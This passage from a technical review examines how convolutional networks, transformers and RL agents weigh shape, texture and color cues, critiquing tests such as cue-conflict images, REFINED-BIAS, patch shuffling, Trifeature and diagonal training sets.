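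The choice of test can change how adversarially trained networks compare with the baseline. The network trained against the largest changes of one type had a shape bias of 73.8% on the conflict images, more than three times the baseline's. On REFINED-BIAS, however, its shape sensitivity was 0.429, below the baseline's 0.563, and its texture sensitivity, 0.503, was also below the baseline's. The training seems to have made the network more shape-biased without making it better at recognizing shapes.

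It is doubtful whether REFINED-BIAS measures a preference. Kim and colleagues argue that it does so more precisely than before, because it first establishes which cues a network can use in pure form, so a failure to recognize one of two competing cues no longer distorts the result. This answers the objection that some conflict images are unrecognizable. But a network could recognize a cat's outline and elephant skin equally well separately and still answer "elephant" whenever they appear together. The 50% on REFINED-BIAS and the 22.2% on the conflict images may both be correct for ResNet-50, because the first compares how well the network uses each cue and the second measures how often it chooses one over the other.

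The test also measures sensitivity to shape and texture on different objects, using hourglasses and iPods for shape and strawberries and cheetahs for texture. A 50% shape preference therefore does not mean that the network could recognize a cat as well by its outline as by its fur. When Kim and colleagues repeated the validation with classes that lacked a distinctive cue, none of the four methods that should have increased shape preference did so significantly. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. A less favorable reading is that the result depends on which classes the researchers choose.

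The new preference score can mislead in the same way as the old ratio. SimCLR, a contrastive method, raised the shape preference to 57.7%, but its shape sensitivity was barely above the baseline, at 0.587, while its texture sensitivity had fallen from 0.568 to 0.430. The two sensitivities are more informative than the ratio and are probably the most useful part of REFINED-BIAS.

The validation is also circular. One purpose of such a test is to find out whether a training method makes a network favor shape, but Kim and colleagues assume the answer and count the test as correct when it agrees. The assumption is reasonable for networks trained to name the shape in images with conflicting cues. It is more debatable for adversarial training, where they expect no effect and treat the large effect on conflict images as an error.

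Kim and colleagues do not reply to this objection directly, but they do check their images against outside measures of the two cues. They extracted depth maps as a stand-in for three-dimensional shape and generated textures with a separate algorithm. The classes that networks recognized best in these images tended to be the ones they recognized best in REFINED-BIAS. The study's conclusions also held without the manual inspection. These results are good evidence that the images contain the intended cues, but they do not show whether training has the expected effects. Kim and colleagues also applied their validation to the method of Burgert and colleagues, which failed it. Either that method is faulty or some of the expectations are wrong, and the validation cannot show which.

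### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measure how much accuracy a network loses when they suppress one cue in ordinary photographs. They call this *reliance*, to distinguish it from the preference that conflict images measure.

To suppress shape, they use patch shuffling, which cuts the image into a grid of squares and puts them in random order. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 by 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide, so whole parts of an object survive and mainly the global shape is lost. A 6 by 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide, and much of the local shape is lost too. To suppress texture, they use a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbors of similar color. This smooths out fine surface detail but keeps strong edges. To suppress color, they convert the image to grayscale.

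The test set had 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They answered by clicking on a category name, because Burgert and colleagues suspect the silhouette icons in the original study steered people toward shape. For each kind of suppression, the table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each network and the group of people kept.

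| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Color suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a recent convolutional network) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
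| CLIP (a transformer trained on images with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

On the 16 categories, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy when the researchers suppressed texture and 24% when they suppressed local shape. It depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes, with exceptions including corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and almost completely failed with only color.

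From these results they conclude that convolutional networks are "not inherently texture-biased" and rely mainly on local shape. The strongest support is the ResNet-50's score of only 28% after patch shuffling, which leaves the texture inside each square intact. If texture were enough for the network, it should have done far better.

Patch shuffling also adds a grid of false edges where unrelated squares meet. To measure the effect of these edges, the researchers copied only the grid lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines do not explain the whole loss, but the lines could account for about half of it in this network. The share due purely to artifacts is uncertain because the lines also interrupt some real contours. The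 lines mattered much less for ConvNeXt V2, which kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 35% with full shuffling.

The false edges may also explain why the result looks so different from that of Brendel and Bethge, who found that VGG-16 lost only about 11 points of accuracy on images scrambled by texture synthesis. Texture synthesis blends its pieces together, so it does not leave hard borders. The networks and scoring also differed, and only a direct comparison would show which difference matters.

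A larger problem with comparing 80% and 28% is that Burgert and colleagues removed much less of the texture than of the shape, as their own check on 800 photographs showed. Their texture measure averages the contrast within small windows and the amount of very fine detail. Their shape measure averages two comparisons of the edges before and after the change. On both scales, 1 means that nothing was lost. The texture measure was still 0.52 after bilateral filtering, while the shape measure fell to 0.18 after shuffling with a 6 by 6 grid. A network that needs both cues equally should therefore do better after the filtering than after the shuffling.

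A stronger filter does not solve the problem. A box blur, which replaces each pixel with the plain average of its neighborhood, cut texture to 0.19, but it also cut shape to 0.36. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no transformation completely removes one cue and leaves the others unchanged, and that the filter can leave detail that still looks like texture.

The two groups also define texture differently. Burgert and colleagues mean fine, repetitive surface detail, which the filter smooths away. Geirhos and colleagues include any region with uniform statistics, even a picture full of bottles. The deep folds in elephant skin are strong edges, so an edge-preserving filter may well keep them, and the filtered photographs could retain most of the "texture" that determined the networks' answers on the conflict images.

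The choice of photographs may also matter. Most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These photographs probably show several cues clearly, so a network can still use the others when one is removed.

Even if suppression removed a cue perfectly, measuring reliance would not show which cue a network prefers. A network that could identify elephants by outline alone or by skin alone would lose no accuracy when either cue was removed. Its reliance on each would be zero, yet it might still answer "elephant" for every cat with elephant skin. The 80% figure therefore does not contradict the low shape bias of the same architecture. Burgert and colleagues distinguish reliance from preference when they introduce their method, but the title of their study, that ImageNet-trained networks "are not biased towards texture", goes further than this distinction allows.

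Their results support a narrower claim, that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends heavily on structure in regions a few dozen pixels wide and much less on how those regions fit together. That structure can be called texture or local shape, depending on the definition, and conflict images contain some of both. Better training reduces this dependence considerably.

Using the same method, Burgert and colleagues found that the cues a network relies on vary with the subject of the images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. On most of the medical datasets, the networks lost a lot of accuracy without color, which carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and in skin. On the aerial and satellite photographs, they relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday pictures, probably because fields and residential areas differ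 more in pattern than in outline. All these networks had the same architecture, so the differences must come from the training images and the task.

### Different objects from the same patches

None of the tests so far isolates global shape very well, because silhouettes have local contours and shuffling adds false edges. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) use pairs of images made of the same patches, arranged to depict a different object in each. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, produces the patches.

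The Configural Shape Score measures a network's ability to recognize both images in a pair. The two images contain matching patches, so a network can distinguish the objects only by how the patches are arranged. BagNet, for example, ignores the position of its patches, so it has nearly the same evidence for both images and should give the same answer for both. That answer might be right for one image, but it would be wrong for the other.

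Doshi and colleagues object to contrasting shape with texture. The contrast treats the cues as mutually exclusive, although a network or a person can use both, and it obscures how well a network uses each one. They tested 86 pretrained networks with the Configural Shape Score, which measures use of the arrangement of an object's parts. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor shape bias on conflict images fully accounted for the score, so a high shape bias does not guarantee that a network uses the arrangement of parts. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that shape recognition in conflict images follows edges rather than silhouettes. Networks with higher Configural Shape Scores also did better on other tests that require shape.

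The score also has limits. A diffusion model can only make the anagrams that its training allows, and Doshi and colleagues note that these may cover a small part of the possible arrangements. The images also test the configuration of whole objects, not how a network combines separate parts into new objects.

### Shape information inside texture-biased networks

All these tests measure only a network's answers. Linear decoders can find shape information that the network has but does not use. Hermann and colleagues froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, recorded their activations for the conflict images, and trained decoders to name either the shape or the texture. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

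From the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the decoder got 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures right. From the same layer of ResNet-50, it got 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures. Yet this AlexNet itself named the shape of only 19.3% of the conflict images, and this ResNet-50 only 16.3%. Most of the information needed to answer by shape was in the activations, but the networks answered by texture. This is the latency problem that Baker and colleagues described, and these results measure how much shape information goes unused.

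The decoder's accuracy for shape fell after the convolutional layers, in AlexNet's fully connected layers and in ResNet-50 after the step that averages each filter's response over all positions. Averaging discards where things are, so a loss of shape information there is unsurprising. The researchers trained the decoder on conflict images with shape labels, so it could learn to ignore the texture, which nothing in ordinary ImageNet training had required the network to do.

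Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of a network's units respond to each cue. They repainted photographs with several textures to produce two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the two images have the same shape and different textures, and in the other, they have the same texture and different objects. For each unit they calculated $\rho$, the correlation between its activations for the two images over many pairs. If a unit responds to shape, its activations should be similar for two images with the same shape. The correlation gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations, which is the amount that one of them reveals about the other:

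$$\text{MI} \geq -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

The inequality assumes that a unit's activations follow a bell curve. Islam and colleagues calculated the number of units for each cue by adding up the correlations over all units and scaling the totals. Of the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50, they attributed 349 to shape, 692 to texture and the rest to neither. In a ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, they attributed 536 to shape and 477 to texture.

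These counts are useful for comparing networks but are probably not accurate as totals. The smallest BagNet processes patches of only 9 by 9 pixels and cannot use the outline of an object, yet its count for shape was 276 units. A large part of the ResNet-50's 349 may therefore not concern the outlines of objects either.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether an object's outline can be recovered from a frozen network. By "shape" they mean the flat silhouette, a narrower definition than that of Geirhos and colleagues. They trained a small add-on of three convolutional layers to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to an object, and scored the overlap between the marked and true regions, with 100 for a perfect match. A frozen ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 79.8. Training the whole network raised the score only to 82.2, and a ResNet-50 with random weights scored 58.0. So the ImageNet-trained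 network already had nearly all the information needed to outline objects, though it had not been trained to do so. Most of this information appeared early in training, with 97% of the final score reached after ten passes through ImageNet.

This information was much less useful on repainted photographs. When Islam and colleagues gave the ImageNet-trained network stylized versions of the test images, the overlap was 45.7, compared with 60.3 for a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The add-on had learned from ordinary photographs, so it may have been finding objects partly by their surfaces. Islam and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained the add-on using only the units most specific to one cue. With the ImageNet-trained network, the texture units produced better outlines than the shape units.

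## Training sets in which shape, texture and color predict the label equally well

When researchers draw training images in which the cues predict the label equally well, networks usually rely more on color than on shape. Whether they rely more on shape or texture varies across experiments and seems to depend on how the researchers drew the texture.

### Trifeature and Navon images

Hermann and Lampinen call their main image set Trifeature. Each image is 224 pixels square and contains one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colors. They drew the shape inside a 128-pixel square, rotated it by up to 45 degrees in either direction, and placed it at a random position where all of it was visible. Then they applied a color and an independently rotated texture. The full set has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 images. The networks received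 the images uncropped, so the whole outline was always available.

Hermann and Lampinen sampled from this set to make two cues correlated. They randomly paired each shape with a color, such as triangles with red and trapezoids with orange, and set the probability that a shape appears in its paired color. At a probability of 0.5, half of the triangles are red. At 0.1, the cues are unrelated, because one triangle in ten would be red by chance. At 1, every triangle is red and the cues are redundant. The training images used seven values of each cue, so only 7 of the 49 possible combinations of shape and color occur at this setting.

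The second image set consists of Navon figures, named after the psychologist David Navon. Each is a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of many small S's. Hermann and Lampinen treat the large letter as the shape and the small letters as the texture. They drew all 650 pairs of different letters at five positions, for a total of 3,250 images, and rotated the large letter and the small ones independently. Both cues are letters from the same alphabet, so they differ mainly in size, whereas shape and texture in Trifeature also differ in kind.

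For both sets, linear decoders read the cues from the list of activations $a$ in one layer of a frozen network. To read shape, for example, the decoder has a set of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each shape $c$, and it calculates the probability of that shape as

$$p(c \mid a) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot a + b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{w_{c'} \cdot a + b_{c'}}}$$

Training a decoder changes only the decoder's weights and constants. Hermann and Lampinen trained a separate decoder for each cue at each layer, both before and after training the network. They call a cue enhanced if it becomes more decodable as the network trains, and suppressed if it becomes less decodable. They always trained the decoders on images with unrelated cues, because with redundant cues a decoder could have scored perfectly on shape by using color.

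### What a network holds before training

The activations of an untrained network, with its random weights, already contain a good deal of information about the image. In Trifeature, a decoder could identify color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and also from an untrained ResNet-50. Accuracy was lower for shape and lowest for texture, but both were well above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven values. The order was the same in both architectures and at every layer of AlexNet that Hermann and Lampinen tested.

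It is not very surprising that color comes first, because a filter with random weights responds more strongly to some colors than to others wherever it is applied on the object. Recognizing a shape such as a triangle requires the decoder to combine responses from several places. Texture's last place is less obvious, since texture is also the same all over the object, but telling two fine patterns apart probably takes filters suited to those patterns.

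On the Navon figures, decoders identified both the large and the small letters from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. With an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% for both. So the clear gap between shape and texture in Trifeature may be partly due to its particular textures.

Hermann and Lampinen suggest that decodability before training reflects a network's inductive bias. To test this, they first trained networks to name one cue while the other cues varied independently of it. The named cue became highly decodable, while the others became less decodable than before training but stayed above chance.

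Texture was also the cue that networks learned least consistently. Hermann and Lampinen measured how similarly each network represented pairs of images, then correlated these similarities between networks. The correlation was 0.62 between two networks trained to name shape, 0.41 between two trained to name texture, and 0.62 between two untrained networks, so training on texture made networks less alike.

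### Two redundant cues

When shape and color predicted the label equally well, the trained AlexNet represented color almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. When shape and texture did, it represented shape much better than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same order in both cases. As the hypothesis predicts, this order matches how well each cue could be decoded before training. Hermann and Lampinen did not pair color with texture, so the ranking of color above texture is inferred from the other two pairs.

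Training could make one of two redundant cues harder to decode. When shape and color both predicted every label perfectly, shape was less decodable in two of AlexNet's layers after training than before. When shape and texture both did, the same happened to texture in the last convolutional layer. A cue can therefore become less decodable during training even though it predicts the label, if another cue predicts it equally well.

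Hermann and Lampinen also tested pairs in which one cue predicted the label perfectly and the second was only correlated with it. They expected the second cue to become steadily more decodable as the correlation rose. Instead, it stayed at or below its untrained level, and the amount of suppression hardly changed with the strength of the correlation. Only when the two cues agreed 90% of the time did the second become slightly more decodable than before training. (In a separate experiment on strings of ones and zeros, they set an easy cue against a harder but more reliable one.)

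These results all concern what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses to answer. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) tested the answers in *DiagViB-6*. Their images each show one handwritten digit and vary in position, hue, lightness, scale, shape (which digit it is) and texture. They trained a network to name one of these cues while a second was perfectly correlated with it. For example, when the network had to name the digit, every 2 might be blue, every 4 red and every 3 green. They then tested it on combinations it had not been trained on, such as a red 2. A network that had learned the digit would still be right, but one that had learned the hue would be wrong every time.

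A ResNet-18 trained to classify the digit got almost none of these test images right when hue had been the redundant cue, so it had learned hue. When texture was the redundant cue, it classified digits about as well as a network trained with unrelated cues. When it was trained to classify the texture, with the digit as the redundant cue, its accuracy was close to zero. The network never used texture in place of any other cue. It therefore favored color over shape and shape over texture, as in Trifeature, though the images and the measure were different.

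The ResNet-18 also had difficulty with texture when the cues were unrelated, classifying it correctly 62% of the time, compared with at least 99% for every other cue. Eulig and colleagues warn that they chose the values of each cue by intuition, so the ranking applies only to their dataset. They also found that the ranking was fragile, since accuracy on the test combinations rose from zero to 98% when 5% of the training images broke the link between digit and hue.

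### The diagonal training set

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on data in which each of several cues predicted the label by itself. With two cues, such as color and shape, the possible combinations form a grid with a row for each color and a column for each shape. The training set uses only the diagonal cells, where the first color goes with the first shape, the second with the second, and so on. The off-diagonal cells are the test set. With three cues, the grid becomes a cube. For example, each class might have its own size, shape and color, with small objects in class 1, triangles in class 2 and blue objects in class 3. A network that puts a small blue triangle in class 1 is using size, one that puts it in class 2 is using shape, and one that puts it in class 3 is using color.

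The score for each cue is an accuracy over the whole grid. With $K$ cues that each have $L$ values, the grid has $L^K$ cells. Let $v$ stand for a cell, $v_k$ for its value of cue $k$, and $P_v(v_k)$ for the share of images in that cell that the network puts in the class that goes with $v_k$. The accuracy for cue $k$ is the average of this share over all cells:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{v} P_v(v_k)$$

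A grid of two cues with three values each has nine cells. A network that uses only color gives the right color in all nine, for a color accuracy of 100%, but the right shape only in the three diagonal cells, for a shape accuracy of 33.3%. A network cannot score 100% on both.

Scimeca and colleagues used dSprites, a public set of images of simple shapes on a black background that vary in shape, scale, orientation and position. They added four colors, which brought the number of images to almost three million, and made color, scale, shape and orientation predict the label equally well. The images have no texture. They trained a fully connected network, a small residual network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points.

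All three architectures relied on color far more than on any other cue, with an accuracy near 100% on color. The fully connected network and the vision transformer scored about 33.3% on the other cues, as they would if they used color alone. ResNet20 also learned scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When Scimeca and colleagues left color out of the redundant cues, scale became the dominant cue and the order of the others stayed the same. The results varied little between starting points.

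They repeated the experiment with UTKFace, a collection of about 33,000 face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity. When these three cues predicted the label equally well, all three architectures favored ethnicity, then gender, then age, though none dominated as color had. None of the three explained the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal images, so the networks must have used something else that the labels did not cover.

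Scimeca and colleagues interpret the preference for ethnicity as a preference for skin color, in line with the results on the simple shapes. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate skin color, since the ethnicity labels also correlate with differences in facial features and hair. Whatever the explanation, they worry that a network may learn to use a sensitive attribute instead of the intended cue when both predict the training label equally well.

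### Why the simple cue wins

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order in which networks prefer the cues by how many solutions use each one. Many settings of a network's weights give nearly zero error on the diagonal images. Some of these settings make the network classify by color, while others make it classify by shape or orientation. If far more of them use color, training will usually end at one that does.

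The solutions that use each cue cannot be counted directly, so Scimeca and colleagues compared the regions of weight space around known solutions. To get networks that used the less preferred cues, they trained on the full grid of cue combinations with labels for one cue. They then shifted each network's weights in a random direction and retrained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on the diagonal images, where every cue predicts the label. Networks that started near a color solution returned to color even after a large shift, while those that started near a shape, scale or orientation solution turned to color as the shift grew. From hardest to easiest to dislodge, the solutions ranked color, shape, scale, orientation. ResNet20's order of preference was the same except that scale came before shape.

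In a second comparison, they connected a color solution to an orientation solution with a curve of weight settings that all had nearly zero error on the diagonal images. Networks along most of the curve classified images by color, and only those near the end used orientation. Error also rose more gently around color solutions than around orientation solutions as the weights changed. These results all suggest that color solutions are more numerous, but the evidence is indirect because each result covers only a few of the very many directions in which the weights can change.

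Scimeca and colleagues attribute the imbalance to color being a simpler rule than the other cues. They base this on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This can't be computed exactly, so they instead counted the weights in the smallest ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Color needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 weights were not enough to learn orientation.

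A theoretical result that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and coworkers published in 2019 connects complexity to the number of solutions. If someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability $p(f)$ of getting a particular function $f$ is limited by

$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on it. If $a$ is 1, for example, the limit for a function that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times lower. Simple functions can therefore occupy much more of the space than complex ones.

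The ranking by weights matches ResNet20's order of preference. But the measure of complexity comes from the same type of network whose preferences it is supposed to explain, so it is nearly circular to explain which cue a larger ResNet learns first by which cue a tiny ResNet can learn. The bound also concerns random weights, and training does not pick randomly among the solutions. The explanation would have stronger support if a measure of complexity made without a network gave the same order.

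A simpler explanation is that networks stop learning new cues once they have learned one that works. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) trained fully connected networks to sort black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels into three classes. One cue was the arrangement of 27 pixels: spread evenly in the first class, clustered in the center in the second and gathered in the corner in the third. The other was a set of three small symbols: one plus sign and two crosses for the first class, two plus signs and one cross for the second, and three plus signs for the third. Either cue alone was enough to classify all or nearly all of the images correctly.

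The networks trained on both cues together classified 96% of images correctly when only the scatter was present, and 33% when only the symbols were present, which is chance level for three classes. Networks trained only on the symbols reached 100%, so the symbols could be learned, but this took 849 epochs on average, compared with 95 for the scatter alone. The pattern held with one to ten hidden layers. When the scatter was wrong in 23% of the training images, the networks learned to use the symbols as well.

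Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that both rules would bring the training error equally low, and that the network learns the scatter rule because it reaches that rule first. This explanation does not require the scatter rule to have more solutions. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from the explanation that networks learn the cue with the most solutions, since that cue is probably also the fastest to find. Both explanations agree with the finding that networks learn the cue that is most decodable before training. The scatter is also only loosely comparable to texture, because the classes differ in where the pixels lie, and a fully connected network can use pixel positions directly.

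### Agents in a maze

Color and shape can also be redundant cues in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem, which had the goal's color, and a red line, which had its shape. Excluding mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

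Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The software shrinks each picture of the maze from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent's preference may therefore have been partly for the object it could detect.

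The researchers built a simpler maze of five by five squares, where both objects were always visible, and used pure colors. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, with identical settings except for the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes. A trained agent reached an object in about four steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. Because agents sometimes walked over an object by accident, the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

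Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the yellow gem. The random seed alone caused these differences, even though all the agents were about equally good at the training task. With a blue line, some agents could no longer reliably reach either object.

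Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace these results to how computers store color. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is high in red and green and has no blue. An agent can detect a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both, and the training rewards each equally. An agent that relies on the red channel detects a yellow gem but not a green line, so it moves to the gem. In a further test with 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, some preferred a red line to a green one, and about as many preferred the green one. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem.

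This is good evidence that much of the apparent preference for color over shape is a preference for a channel. But an agent that relied only on the green channel would detect the green line and the yellow gem equally well, so some other cue, perhaps shape, must make the agents choose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel, against a black background, and tested them with a yellow line and a red gem. They expected the agents to pursue the line, but about half pursued the gem, and the researchers do not know why.

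A few seeds also produced very unusual agents. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. Another did worse than random when each line appeared in a single channel. So a single training run can be a poor guide to what the architecture usually learns in this setting, where the network and task are much smaller than in ImageNet studies. Scimeca and colleagues found little variation between seeds, but they compared broad cues such as color and shape, and did not look at which part of the color information a network used.

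### Why ImageNet networks choose texture

The preference for color is fairly easy to reconcile with the results on photographs, because color is easy to extract and perfectly reliable in the synthetic sets, whereas a car in a photograph can be any color. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained networks on six collections of photographs and tested them on grayscale copies and on copies with swapped color channels, which turn a strawberry blue. Accuracy fell on the grayscale copies and fell further on the swapped ones. The size of the loss depended more on the collection than on which of four convolutional architectures the network had. Networks trained to distinguish 200 kinds of birds lost far more accuracy on grayscale copies than networks trained on breeds of cats and dogs. Losses were smaller in networks that had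 first been trained on ImageNet.

Shape against texture is the harder case, because shape beats texture in Trifeature and *DiagViB-6*, but ImageNet-trained networks mostly classify by texture when the two conflict. Part of the disagreement comes from the measurement. Hermann and Lampinen measured how accurately a decoder could recover each cue from a network's activations. By that measure, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet also favors shape in its last convolutional layer, even though it classifies by texture. The measurement cannot be the full explanation, because Eulig and colleagues measured the networks' predictions and still found that shape won.

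A larger part of the explanation is probably that the studies use "texture" to mean different things. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, a June 2026 preprint by Park, Lee and colleagues, adds a case in which networks relied on texture in synthetic images. The researchers trained a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer to name one of four shapes. Each image also had one of four textures, which strongly predicted the answer. On test images where shape and texture conflicted, the convolutional network gave the texture's class 88% of the time and the shape's class 6% of the time, compared with 94% and 4% for the transformer.

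| Images | Texture | Shape | Preferred cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature (Hermann and Lampinen) | Pattern with no color of its own, identifiable within 10 by 10 pixels | Simple outline up to 128 pixels wide | Shape, by decodability |
| *DiagViB-6* (Eulig and colleagues) | Crops of grayscale texture pictures inside the digit | Handwritten digit | Shape, by answers |
| Digits (Park and colleagues) | Pattern specific to each class, drawn in the digit's strokes | Handwritten digit | Texture, by answers |
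| Cue-conflict images, ImageNet-trained networks | Photographed surface with its colors and bits of objects, spread over the image | Outline of an everyday object | Texture, by answers |

The two sets of digits are the most useful to compare because their shapes are nearly the same but the results are opposite. In *DiagViB-6*, the texture was so hard to read that a network could not identify it reliably even when it had nothing else to learn. Park and colleagues report that texture was highly decodable from all ten of the representations they examined for their digits, including those of two untrained networks, while the decodability of shape varied a lot. In both studies, networks learned the more readable cue, which was shape in *DiagViB-6* and texture in Park and colleagues' digits. The rule that Hermann and Lampinen found in Trifeature may hold for all of these images.

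The texture in the cue-conflict images is much richer than the patterns in Trifeature because it includes the color and pieces of contour that Burgert and colleagues object to. Color alone beat shape in Trifeature, but it can hardly account for most of the texture bias in ImageNet-trained networks, since they lose little accuracy on grayscale photographs. The contour fragments and the texture's larger area are more likely to matter.

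Shapes also vary less in Trifeature than in ImageNet. Trifeature triangles differ only in position and by a rotation of up to 45 degrees. In ImageNet, an elephant's outline varies between photographs, while its skin looks much the same. A network that learned the easiest reliable cue could therefore learn shape in Trifeature and skin texture in ImageNet with the same inductive bias. This would also explain how a network could learn texture rather than shape in ImageNet even if both predicted the labels equally well.

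Park and colleagues tested the effect of prominence more directly by laying a pattern over small photographs of ten kinds of objects and varying its strength. They trained a simple classifier on each of seven fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks. In the training images, the pattern always matched the object's class, whatever its strength. When the pattern made up 15% of the mixture, the classifiers chose the pattern's class for 60% of the test images in which the pattern and object conflicted. When it made up 50%, they chose it for 90%.

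## Easy cues against reliable cues

The pattern that Park and colleagues laid over photographs predicted the label perfectly during training. In real photographs, a cue that is easy to pick up can sometimes predict the wrong label, while another cue is harder to extract but more reliable. Relying mainly on the more reliable cue would minimize errors, but networks often rely on the easier one.

### A linear cue against an XOR cue

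Hermann and Lampinen tested this on lists of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. The first 16 digits carried an easy cue, which a single linear layer can read. The other 16 carried a hard cue, the exclusive or (XOR) of two of them, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1 and 0 otherwise. The remaining 14 were random. For each input, the researchers chose a label, then independently reversed each cue's value with a fixed probability. The XOR cue agreed with the label 90% of the time throughout, while the easy cue's agreement ranged from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%.

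A linear layer cannot compute XOR. It multiplies the two units by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds a constant $b$, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. To be correct on (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, so $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$ must be positive. To be correct on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs $b \leq 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \leq 0$, so the same sum must be zero or negative. A hidden layer solves the problem because one hidden unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output can subtract the second from the first.

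The network had several hidden layers, so it could compute XOR easily. Hermann and Lampinen trained it on 256 examples and measured its use of each cue on test sets in which the other cue was random. When the easy cue predicted the label poorly, the network relied on XOR. But when the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the XOR cue, which was right 90% of the time. Because the two cues err independently, following XOR is always best when they disagree. A network that used only the easy cue would be ten percentage points less accurate than one that used only XOR.

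The small training set does not explain this by itself. There are 120 ways to choose two units from 16. The XOR of the right pair should match the label in about 230 of the 256 examples, and that of any other pair in about 128, give or take 8, so a program that checked every pair would easily find the right one. Gradient descent does not check pairs this way. No single unit in the XOR half is correlated with the label, so early in training there is little signal to move the weights toward the right pair, while the easy cue provides a clear signal from the start.

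Hermann and Lampinen also tracked training when the easy cue predicted the label correctly only 65% of the time. Before training, a decoder could read the easy cue with about 75% accuracy and could not read XOR at all. The network learned the easy cue first, and its use of that cue declined as it learned XOR, though not to chance. Decodability before training predicted which cue the network would learn first, but not how much it would use each cue in the end.

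When the network relied on the easy cue, decoders could not recover the hard cue, XOR, from its last hidden layer, and nonlinear decoders trained on 2,048 examples did little better. Decoders could still recover single input units from that layer with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept information about the inputs to XOR without combining them. In the latency problem, by contrast, a decoder can still recover the unused cue.

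### Setting reliability and ease separately

XOR and a linear rule are different kinds of rule, so it is hard to say how much easier one is to learn than the other. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made data that let them adjust two properties of a cue independently. *Predictivity* is how often the cue agrees with the correct label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input.

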